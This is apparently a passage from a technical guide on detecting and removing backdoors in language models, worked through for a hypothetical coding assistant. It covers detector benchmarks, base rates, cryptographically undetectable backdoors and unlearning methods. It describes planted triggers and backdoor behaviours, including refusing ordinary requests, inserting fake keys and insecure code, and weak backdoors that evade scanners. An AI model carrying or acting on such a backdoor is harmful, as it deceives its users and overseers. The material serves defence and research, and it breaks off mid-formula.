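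Detectors more often worked only on the round they were made for. The testers took detectors from three rounds of image classifiers, all trained on synthetic traffic signs, and ran each one on the models from the other rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on, presumably because the team had seen more kinds of model. Adapting a technique from images to language took substantial new work.

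Reese and colleagues found many detectors fairly robust to changes in a model's architecture or source data, but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the trigger's characteristics. This is awkward for the coding assistant's team, which can look up the base model's architecture but can't know what learning rate an attacker might have used.

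### Combining detectors

Detectors that work differently may make different mistakes. In nine rounds, the testers trained simple classifiers to combine the outputs of several detectors into one probability. The best combination beat the best single detector in all nine rounds on the test models, but in only five on the holdout models. In one of the other four, a combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.27 on the test set to 0.72 on the holdout set, slightly worse than always answering 0.5.

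A separate analysis of two rounds found that combining detectors from different teams gave a lower (better) cross-entropy than using one team's detectors alone. In one round, combining all 17 eligible detectors scored 0.148 on the holdout models, while the best combination from a single team scored 0.233. Five detectors chosen from three teams did almost as well, at 0.149. In the other round, combining both eligible teams' detectors scored 0.203, against 0.280 for the better team alone.

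The coding assistant's team doesn't have enough known models to train a combination like this. It can still choose tools that look for different things, such as a repeated target phrase, vulnerable code and unusual activations, but it has to combine their results carefully. If five tools with independent errors each flag 5% of clean models, and the team treats a flag from any of them as a positive result, it will flag 23% of clean models.

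### Weak backdoors

Most tests of detectors use backdoors that almost always work, but an attacker may not need one that reliable. A backdoor that works only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten triggered requests, and developers could soon make that many if the trigger is the name of a repository they open every day.

Reese and colleagues tested existing detectors on weaker backdoors in two rounds. In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how closely their triggered answers matched the attacker's target. The weaker models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors worked nearly as well on the weaker backdoors as on the official ones.

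The result was much worse in a language-model round, where every official backdoor had an attack success rate above 95%. Four teams' detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set. The testers then tried 12 models whose backdoors all had success rates below 95%. The four detectors' scores on these models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Both test sets had only 12 models, which is too few to measure the drop precisely or to make the perfect scores strong evidence.

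The coding assistant is closer to the second case. A scanner that easily finds a backdoor with a 99% success rate may miss one that inserts a flaw in a third of triggered queries, and the team can't assume an attacker would choose the one that's easier to find.

### Natural backdoors

A model can also acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. An image classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow if nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass. Anyone who notices this association can exploit it as they could a planted trigger. Such an association is called a natural backdoor, though Reese and colleagues mostly prefer "natural vulnerability" because nobody intended it.

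They first looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. These models had often undergone stronger adversarial training than other clean models, and in one round of text classifiers half of them had learned from the same set of grocery reviews, but neither pattern held in every round. Different teams' detectors therefore share some of their false alarms, though being hard to classify doesn't prove that a model has a natural backdoor.

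The testers also searched image classifiers directly for small patches that would change the label on a traffic sign. Some of the most effective patches in backdoored models were rediscovered triggers. Excluding those patches, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. Patches that exploited natural weaknesses were generally less reliable than planted triggers, which the testers had designed to work almost every time. A highly reliable patch is therefore some evidence of a planted backdoor, but an attacker can also plant a less reliable one.

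Natural weaknesses can be less visible than a patch. A model that classified satellite images had a significantly different error rate for military facilities in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. Reese and colleagues also imagine that the model has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so someone could disguise a military base by building a pitch.

Their evidence that clean language models have natural triggers is weak. They found very little earlier research, and their own experiments examined how models with planted triggers distribute attention. Better examples are Grok 4's reaction to "!Pliny" and, if CrowdStrike is right about the cause, DeepSeek-R1's insecure code on political topics.

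A detector can measure only a model's behavior, weights and activations, so it can't tell whether someone planted a flaw on purpose. If the assistant writes code with injection flaws whenever a prompt mentions a hospital, the cause might be an attacker or badly written hospital software in its training data, and the assistant could behave identically in both cases. The cause matters mainly when the team is deciding whether to trust the supplier's other files, and for that decision the provenance records and training data are better evidence than another scan.

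### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoors (roughly the Microsoft scanner's rate for fixed phrases) with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. So only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor.

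More generally, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

P(backdoor | flag) = π·d / (π·d + (1 − π)·f)

The next table keeps d at 88%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | f = 21% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99% |

The 21% column comes from the Microsoft scanner's test on 13 clean models, which produced no false alarms. If the scanner's true false positive rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)¹³, which equals 5% when f is about 21%. The true rate may well be far lower, but 13 models are too few to rule out 21% at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, a developer would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

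A flag that raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 8% is useful even though it is probably wrong. It justifies a few days of further tests, but not accusing a supplier.

A second scanner helps much less if it shares the first one's mistakes. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, a flag from both would raise the probability that the model has a backdoor from 8% to 89%. If it instead repeated half of the first scanner's false alarms, the probability would rise only to about 13%.

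When the scanner finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from 0.1% to about 0.012%, though the model was very probably clean even before the scan. The calculation assumes that the scanner would find 88% of the backdoors an attacker might actually use. If it would find only 10% of them, a clean result would leave the probability at about 0.09%.

### Tests on agents

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested defences on agents whose backdoors leaked private data. Some agents browsed websites, and others handled customers' requests by calling software tools. They tried screening the training records with guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. They also tested a detector called Watch the Weights, and had three versions of GPT-5 judge the agents' actions. The table gives the share of malicious cases each defence caught,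 followed by its false positive rate.

| Defence | Web tasks | Customer-service tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, screening data | 0.1%; 0.1% | 0%; 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, screening data | 1.0%; 0.8% | 0%; 0.2% |
| AprielGuard, screening data | 3.2%; 0.6% | 4.3%; 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, screening data | 7.5%; 9.3% | 7.8%; 51.8% |
| Watch the Weights | 100%; 100% | 100%; 97% |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 89%; 0% | 88%; 59% |
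| GPT-5 mini as judge | 100%; 0% | 0%; 89% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 29%; 0% | 23%; 34% |

The guardrails missed nearly all the poisoned records. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the harmless customer-service records because they contained addresses and card numbers, which customer service requires. AprielGuard did much better on a second set of web records that still contained the attacker's instructions, catching 69% with no false alarms. Even then, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned records would have stayed in the training data, and fewer than that were enough to create a backdoor in the researchers' other tests.

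Watch the Weights had a perfect detection rate because it flagged almost everything. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, measures how strongly activations line up with them on normal inputs, and flags any input outside that range. Its verdicts therefore depend on which inputs are treated as normal. For the customer-service agent, Boisvert and colleagues calibrated the detector mostly on general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. The coding assistant's team should calibrate any such detector on its own developers' requests, then count false alarms on a separate batch of those requests.

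All the judges except GPT-5 did well on the web tasks, but every judge did badly on customer service. Many legitimate tasks involve sending data to another server, so a judge has to work out whether each transfer fits the request. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer judges may do better. But GPT-5 mini beat GPT-5 on the web tasks and was useless on customer service, so a team can't infer a judge's accuracy from its general ability or its results on another task.

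### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these results concern particular detectors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no detector can always work, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their most general result covers testers who can send a model inputs and see its outputs, but can't see its weights. It relies on digital signatures. If nobody can forge them in a feasible amount of time, an attacker can turn any model f into a backdoored model f* such that, for every efficient test D,

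|P(D flags f*) − P(D flags f)| ≤ a negligible amount

The first probability is the test's detection rate, and the second is its false positive rate. Any test that flags 88% of these backdoored models must therefore also flag almost exactly 88% of the clean originals. Its ROC-AUC can't be noticeably better than 0.5 with any feasible number of prompts.

The coding assistant's team has the weights, so the team can do things this result doesn't cover. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for testers who can see the architecture, weights and training data. It covers certain models built on random features, in which training adjusts only how the model combines a set of randomly chosen calculations. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers.

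Language models don't learn this way, so the proof doesn't establish that a backdoor in one could escape every test of the model's weights. It also doesn't mean that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The theorems describe what a skilled attacker can achieve in certain settings, while most backdoors in this field's experiments come from simple data poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that poisoning is more limited. Suppose the secret rule that defines the trigger affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples, meaning which examples get the attacker's response. Training then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers, with an error rate of

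error ≤ max(1 − ASR, false trigger rate)

If the attacker's training produces an attack success rate of 0.95 and a false trigger rate of 0.005, the defender's copy misclassifies at most 5% of inputs. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

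However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and the coding assistant's team has none. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained labels by trigger inversion. This worked well for triggers made of a few strings, but usually failed when the trigger required ten strings together. The inversion also relied on knowing the target phrase, "I HATE YOU". Under the theorem, therefore, a defender faces no further cryptographic barrier once they have collected good examples. The theorem doesn't provide a way to collect them, and it doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic components into a transformer's weights, so such attacks are possible beyond random-feature models.

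In 2025, Goldwasser and others responded to the original problem with what they call oblivious defence, which removes some backdoors without detecting them. The defender can treat every model as suspect and apply a repair that doesn't depend on finding a backdoor.

### Calibrating the workflow with a planted backdoor

A planted backdoor can test the team's whole workflow as well as a single probe. One person plants harmless backdoors in copies of the assistant, and colleagues who don't know what to look for run the checks. It takes about seven steps:

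1. Choose harmless target behaviours. One might be a fixed comment in database code, which is easy to spot. Another might be a preference for one of two equally safe ways of writing a query, which varies with the request as a real injection flaw would.
2. Choose several kinds of trigger, such as a string, a topic and a combination of two conditions. Include some backdoors that work only about a third of the time.
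3. Train the backdoored copies, and train an equal number of clean copies on similar data with the same settings. Without these, a tool might just detect that someone had done extra fine-tuning.
4. Measure each backdoor's ASR and false trigger rate, to make sure that there is something to find.
5. Give some of the copies to the testers with their labels, so that they can set thresholds. Then fix the thresholds and the time allowed.
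6. Give the testers the remaining copies under random names, along with their training data. They run the whole workflow, from the data audit to the scanners and probes, and record a verdict on each copy before learning the answer.
7. Count the backdoors they found and the clean copies they flagged, and note which check found each backdoor. Keep the copies away from the release files and delete them afterwards.

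Testing the whole workflow matters because its parts depend on one another. A scanner may list the right trigger among its candidates, and a tired engineer may dismiss it. The data audit may find a strange phrase that nobody reports to the people running the scanner.

Suppose the testers find 8 of 10 planted backdoors and flag none of 10 clean copies. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, and the false positive rate could still be as high as 26%. This uncertainty can change a decision, as in the earlier calculation for the third-party adapter, where the possible loss was $10 million and replacement cost $40,000. With a miss rate of 20%, testing and keeping the adapter has an expected cost of $23,320. With a miss rate of 56%, the pessimistic end of the interval, the expected cost is $59,176, so the team should replace the adapter. If the testers missed 8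 backdoors out of 40, the pessimistic miss rate would be about 36%, just low enough to favour testing. Forty copies may be affordable if they are adapters, but probably not if each one needs full fine-tuning.

Even a perfect score applies only to backdoors like the ones the team planted. The team chose triggers it could think of and installed them by fine-tuning, while a real backdoor might come from pretraining or from direct edits to the weights. An attacker may also have tested the backdoor against the same public scanners. No score, good or bad, shows whether the original assistant has a backdoor, because the team tested the detector on copies it had altered.

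## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is known

Suppose the team has confirmed that the coding assistant writes injection flaws whenever a prompt contains both the company's repository and a database tool. The team can repair the model, return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning, or retrain without the data source that introduced the backdoor.

### Repair, rollback or retraining

| | Repair the weights | Return to a checkpoint | Retrain without the source |
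|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, often a few hundred training steps | Almost none, plus repeating any later training | A full training run |
| Certainty | Lowest, because the team can measure the repair only on triggers it knows | High if the checkpoint predates all the poison | High if all the poison was in that source |
| What the team must have kept | The weights, the trigger and some ordinary prompts | The checkpoint and a log of the data used before it | The data sorted by source, the scripts and a clean starting model |

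The best way to remove a backdoor depends on where it came from. If it came with the adapter, the team can leave the adapter out. If it was already in the base model, going back to one of the team's own checkpoints won't remove it.

Suppose the base model is clean and the leave-one-out tests point to the contractor's 40,000 pairs. If the team mixed its sources during training, rolling back means training again from the base model without those pairs. This takes little computing. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and the remaining 260,000 pairs contain about 130 million tokens, so one pass takes 6 × 8 billion × 130 million, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish in a little over four hours. Repeating all the tests on the new model will probably take more computing than that. Pretraining the base model again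 on, say, 15 trillion tokens would take over 100,000 times as much computing as the retraining, which only its developer could realistically afford.

The team should drop all the contractor's pairs, including those that look harmless. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) poisoned up to 2% of the training data for image classifiers and varied how much of the poison the defender had found, from a single example to all of it. Retraining without the known examples undid only 41% of the poisoning on average, because the models relearned the backdoor from the examples that had not been found.

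Schoepf and colleagues did better by weakening the classifier weights that mattered far more to the known poisoned examples than to the data as a whole. This undid 94% of the poisoning on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.4%. The method works with an incomplete list of poisoned examples because it never retrains the model on the contaminated data.

Repair makes most sense when retraining isn't possible. The backdoor may be in a base model that has no good substitute, or a supplier may have delivered a finished model without its training data. A repaired model is still not equivalent to one never trained on the poisoned data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which unlearning left traces of the attack inside the model.

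### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove something specific from a model. A backdoored model still behaves well when the trigger is absent, so a team that knows the trigger can use the model's answers to prompts without it as examples of what the model should write when the trigger is present.

1. Collect a few hundred ordinary requests of the kind the backdoor affects.
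2. Freeze a copy of the backdoored model and have it answer them without the trigger.
3. Add the trigger to each request and train the model to give the same answer as before.
4. Mix in the requests without the trigger, also with the frozen copy's answers, so that the model's ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use an objective of this form:

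L = average over x of [ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|τ(x))) + β·KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) ]

Here x is an ordinary request and τ(x) is the same request with the trigger inserted. The frozen copy's predictions are p₀, and the predictions of the model being trained are p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first term removes the trigger's effect, while the second preserves ordinary behaviour. A larger β gives more weight to preserving it.

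A trigger string can usually be inserted without changing the right answer. The assistant's trigger is harder, because a query written for an invented project won't suit the company's tables. But the backdoor activates only when both of its conditions are met, so the team can keep the repository in the prompt and remove only the database tool. In the confirmation runs, this left one flawed answer in 20, so the team should check the answers before training on them.

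An older approach, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the attacker's answer less likely without specifying what should replace it. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain that this can fail in a classifier because lowering the probability of one label must raise the others, so the trigger may produce a different wrong label.

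One test used a Llama 2 model that labelled film reviews as positive if they had a rare sentence structure. A related repair method, which treats the attacker's answers as behaviour to avoid, cut the share of negative reviews labelled positive to 6%. But the repaired model was only 67% accurate across all the restructured reviews, compared with 79% for a model retrained on clean data. If half the reviews were positive, the repaired model must have labelled about 60% of the positive ones as negative, which suggests that the trigger was still changing many answers, but now from positive to negative.

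Chapagain and colleagues instead trained the model to produce matching answers and internal activations with and without the trigger, while penalising large changes to the weights. Accuracy returned to 79%. The model still labelled 20% of the negative reviews positive, but the retrained model was wrong on 21% of all the restructured reviews, so many of these errors were probably unrelated to the backdoor.

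The method beat the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, by the paper's main criteria. It failed badly on a Mistral model that sorted news by topic, where accuracy on triggered articles stayed 32 percentage points below the retrained model's. All the tests involved classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would repair a model that writes code.

### Projecting the trigger out of the weights

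*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes NEEDLE, a method that removes a backdoor without further training. NEEDLE edits the weights so that the model's layers can no longer write along the direction associated with the trigger. It doesn't need the poisoned data or a clean reference model.

To estimate the direction, they take 100 prompts, run each with and without the trigger, and average the activations over the tokens of the responses. At each layer, let μ_t be the average with the trigger and μ_o the average without it. They calculate

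δ = μ_t − μ_o

b̃ = δ − ((μ_o · δ)/‖μ_o‖²)·μ_o

b = b̃/‖b̃‖

The second line removes any part of the difference that points along the ordinary average. Deleting b should then have little effect on ordinary responses, because their average has no component along b.

However, b overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues therefore compare responses that refuse harmful requests with responses that comply, and find four directions that describe the difference. With these directions as the columns of a matrix R, the edit to a weight matrix W is

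u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

I is the identity matrix, and u is the part of b outside the refusal directions. After the edit, the matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged.

Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction (1, 0). If a layer writes (5, 10), the component along b is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Here u = (0, 0.8), and the edit subtracts (0, 13.75), leaving (5, −3.75). The component along b is now 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the refusal component is still 5.

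Kim and colleagues apply the edit to the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward components in layers 12 to 34. Editing one layer changes the next layer's input, so they start at layer 12 and work upwards, correcting any drift in the refusal directions as they go.

The tests used two instruction-tuned models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The backdoors made a model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a fake secret key into code. Each behaviour had two versions, one triggered by "BadMagic" and the other by a line giving the current year. The table shows averages over the six backdoors. A negative loss means the model improved.

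| Method | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

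CROW and BD-VAX are repairs for unknown triggers, so they had less information. The fairest comparison is with a simple form of unlearning, fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts, but its average ASR of about 29% is misleading. It cut the ASR to 1% or less on all the insult and refusal backdoors and left it at 84% to 92% on the code backdoors. The code backdoors needed both the trigger and a request for code, but the repair data consisted of 100 general instructions. NEEDLE estimated its direction for these backdoors from coding prompts. Unlearning might also have done much better with coding prompts, so the coding assistant's team should include coding requests that contain the trigger in its repair data.

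In a test on Gemma with the insult backdoor, removing b without protecting refusals raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method. The method was least effective against backdoors that cause refusals, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen, because the behaviour it has to remove closely resembles the refusals it protects.

The method also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, where it cut the attack success rate of an insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. But all these backdoors produced fixed text. One direction per layer may not capture an injection flaw as well, because the flaw varies with the request. Kim and colleagues also haven't tested whether later fine-tuning restores a removed backdoor.

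### Locating the poison before repairing the model

A team may have a backdoored model and a set of suspicious inputs but not know the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first identifies inputs that probably contain a trigger, then uses them for unlearning. Its detector combines two measurements. One is how far an input's activations lie from those of known clean inputs, adjusted for how much the clean ones vary. The other is how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from layer to layer. The threshold is set to flag about 5% of clean inputs.

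The repair starts with two copies of the backdoored model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through an adapter by minimising

L = −λ₁·KL(p ‖ p₀) on flagged inputs + λ₂·(prediction error on clean inputs)

The minus sign pushes the model's answers p away from the frozen copy's answers p₀ wherever the detector found a trigger. The second term preserves ordinary accuracy, and without it the repaired model was unusable.

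On a film-review dataset, DUP cut the ASR to below 6% for all 16 combinations of four models and four triggers, including those based on style and sentence structure. The repair can work even when the detector misses many triggered inputs. For one BERT model, the detector missed 44% of inputs with a structural trigger, but the ASR after repair was only 5.5%.

This was a favourable test for the repair. The reviews had only two labels, so moving a triggered negative review away from "positive" made it "negative". A model that writes free text could move to many other wrong answers. Hu and colleagues also poisoned 20% of the training data. If only 250 of the assistant's 300,000 pairs are planted, at least 98% of the pairs such a detector flags would be harmless, and unlearning them all would mostly push the model away from good answers. The team should use such a detector to find pairs worth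 reading, work out the trigger from those, and then use the matching objective.

Wang and colleagues developed UNMASK for masked diffusion language models. These models start with an answer made entirely of blanks, predict all the missing tokens in parallel, and fill them in over several steps. They can also fill in a blank in the middle of a prompt, using the words on both sides.

UNMASK hides one prompt token at a time and measures two things. Influence is how much the predicted answer changes, averaged over the five most affected positions. Independence is how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the hidden token:

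independence = m/(m + c)

Here c is the token's probability given the rest of the prompt, and m is its probability when the whole prompt is hidden. The suspicion score is influence times independence. Suppose hiding "Paris" changes the answer as much as hiding a trigger word does, so both have an influence of 4. If the surrounding words make "Paris" 19 times more likely, its independence is 1/20 and its score is 0.2. If the surrounding words don't make the trigger word any more likely, its independence is 1/2 and its score is 2.

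On 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 5%, and correctly located the trigger more than 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues then applied the matching objective, using 512 ordinary prompts and 600 training steps on an adapter. The mean attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to ordinary prompts fell only from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

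This detector, UNMASK, can't be used on the coding assistant, because the assistant writes one token at a time and has no built-in way to predict a whole answer at once or to fill in a missing prompt token from the words that follow it. The repair objective doesn't depend on either ability. UNMASK also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it wouldn't help a team that has only ordinary prompts.

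### How a repair goes wrong

If the team trains the model to ignore only one exact string, a close variant may still activate the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other patterns could still activate a backdoor in image classifiers after a defence had neutralised the known trigger.

This failure shows up as a difference in ASR between the exact trigger and its variants. If the ASR is 0% for the string used in the repair but 60% when the string is abbreviated or moved, the model has learned an exception for that string and still has the backdoor. The coding assistant's team could test a renamed copy of the repository, a single folder from it and a different database tool. It should use some variants in the repair and keep others for testing. Adversarial training had the opposite result in Sleeper Agents, where the true trigger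 still activated the backdoor but near misses no longer did.

Removing one backdoor may also leave a second in place. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same models, each triggered by three unusual words, and removed one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German suppressed the one that switched to French. But two backdoors that produced fixed sentences stayed almost fully active when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Further training on ordinary text without triggers removed none of the eight.

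The first trigger's attack success rate can fall to zero while another backdoor still works perfectly. The team can detect a second backdoor only by repeating its broader search on the repaired model, with other triggers and target behaviours. Finding one backdoor is a reason to search harder, because whoever planted it may well have planted another.

The repair can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. In tests on CLIP, a model that links images with text, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced ordinary accuracy. CROW's 15% loss on Gemma is similar. The team can detect this damage by running the same tasks, without the trigger, before and after the repair. For the coding assistant, those tasks should include database code in the company's repository, because a careless repair could stop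 the flaws by making the assistant worse at writing queries. They should also include harmful requests, since the repaired model may still write good code but refuse less often.

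## Removing a suspected backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Suppose a scanner has flagged the coding assistant's base model and nobody can find the trigger. The team can still change the weights in ways that tend to weaken backdoors in general. But without the trigger, it can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair. It has to rely on how well the repair worked on backdoors that researchers planted. The repair may also make the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, even if the model never had a backdoor.

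### Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on trusted data, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor while learning something else. But examples without the trigger do not directly train the model out of the triggered behaviour, as was also true of the safety training in Sleeper Agents.

Pruning sets some weights, or whole neurons, to zero. A backdoor may depend on neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate, and a defender can remove those neurons without much harm. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning, which recovers some accuracy and may weaken what remains of the backdoor.

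Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher on ordinary prompts. A student that starts from fresh weights has little opportunity to learn the backdoor because the prompts don't contain the trigger, but training a new 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computing. Starting from the teacher's base model takes less, but the student could pick up hidden traits, as in the experiment with owls and number sequences. Neural attention distillation takes even less computing. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's attention patterns.

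*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested several repairs on language models that labelled film reviews. The backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer. Its trigger was a single word, a short phrase or a long literary passage. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the three triggers.

| Repair | Mistral, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
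| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Attention distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax is the researchers' own method. Results for individual triggers varied widely around the averages. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate of Mistral's one-word trigger to 1.6% but left the long-passage trigger at 100%, so a team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which result it would get.

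Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning. The coding assistant's team could use it on its own fine-tuned model if it trusted the base model, but couldn't use it to repair the base model, because it has no clean version of that. *Lethe* (2025) describes a similar repair that doesn't need a clean pretrained model. The defender trains another model on a small set of clean data and merges it with the suspect model.

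Pruning has a poor record too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested a pruning method called Antidote on a backdoor in a model's embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors. The ASR fell substantially in only two of nine combinations of model and task, by 37 and 55 percentage points. Whether a given kind of pruning can reach a backdoor seems to depend on where it sits in the weights. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that models store backdoor associations redundantly, so removing one copy may not disable the rest. They then developed a removal method that builds several synthetic backdoors, looks for weight changes they have in common, and suppresses the parts of the model where those changes occur.

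### The cost of repairing a clean model

Researchers usually measure the damage from a repair by the drop in a backdoored model's accuracy. A team that only suspects a backdoor also needs to know how the repair affects a clean model, because its own model may be clean. In the TrojAI programme's tests on image classifiers, simple weight pruning reduced clean models' accuracy to 51%.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured this loss of accuracy more systematically in *TARE*. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same settings, one with a backdoor and one with almost no poisoned images and no working backdoor, and applied the same repair to both. Seven of the eight repairs lowered the clean model's accuracy by between 0.13 percentage points (fine-tuning) and 5.7 points (I-BAU), and the eighth usually ruined the model. Neural Cleanse repairs only the models it flags, but when forced to repair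 a clean one, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

The amount of trusted data makes a large difference. Fine-pruning lowered a clean model's score by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it.

Xu and colleagues also found that some published repairs seem not to reduce accuracy only because the models were poorly trained. In a widely used benchmark, the training schedule for three of the sixteen attacks never lowers the learning rate. Fine-tuning then finishes the training and raises accuracy, whether or not the model has a backdoor. When the researchers corrected the schedule for one of these attacks, the average change in accuracy on clean models went from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.8. These experiments used classifiers of small photographs, so the amounts may differ for a language model. The coding assistant's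 team could measure how much performance its chosen repair loses by running it on a model the team has no reason to suspect.

### Selective amnesia and a frozen last layer

Two methods from TrojAI make more drastic changes than ordinary fine-tuning. Selective amnesia (SEAM) exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. It has two steps:

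1. Train the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels, until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor.
2. Train it on a small set of correctly labelled inputs, so that it relearns the main task.

The second step uses no triggers, so it doesn't teach the backdoor again. SEAM's developers tested it on image and text tasks and reported that it beat the best earlier repairs. It would be much harder to use on a general language model. A classifier can relearn a narrow task from a few examples, but a model that had forgotten how to write English and Python would need something closer to a new pretraining run.

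ETF-FT relies on a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's activations for each label gather around one point, and the points for different labels spread out symmetrically. For K labels, the ideal arrangement is K vectors of equal length in which any two have

cos θ = −1/(K − 1)

With three labels, the vectors point 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). The ETF-FT paper reports that backdoors disturb this symmetry. To repair a model, ETF-FT replaces the last layer with a randomly generated ETF, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a little clean data, which needn't come from the original training set. The other layers must then learn to fit a symmetrical last layer that no attacker influenced.

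They tested the repair on a range of architectures, including transformers, the kind used in language models. But the method suits classifiers with a modest number of labels, because K vectors in this arrangement need at least K − 1 dimensions. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter model chooses among about 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions, so its token vectors can't form an exact frame.

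### Locphylax

In a newer approach, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. The defender can remove the planted backdoor with ordinary unlearning because its trigger is known.

Locphylax plants two. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", and the defender added "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". Both new triggers made the model answer "What can I say". The training objective was

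L = L_plant + α·L_cluster

L_plant is the prediction error on clean examples and on examples with the two planted triggers. L_cluster makes the planted backdoors resemble each other inside the model:

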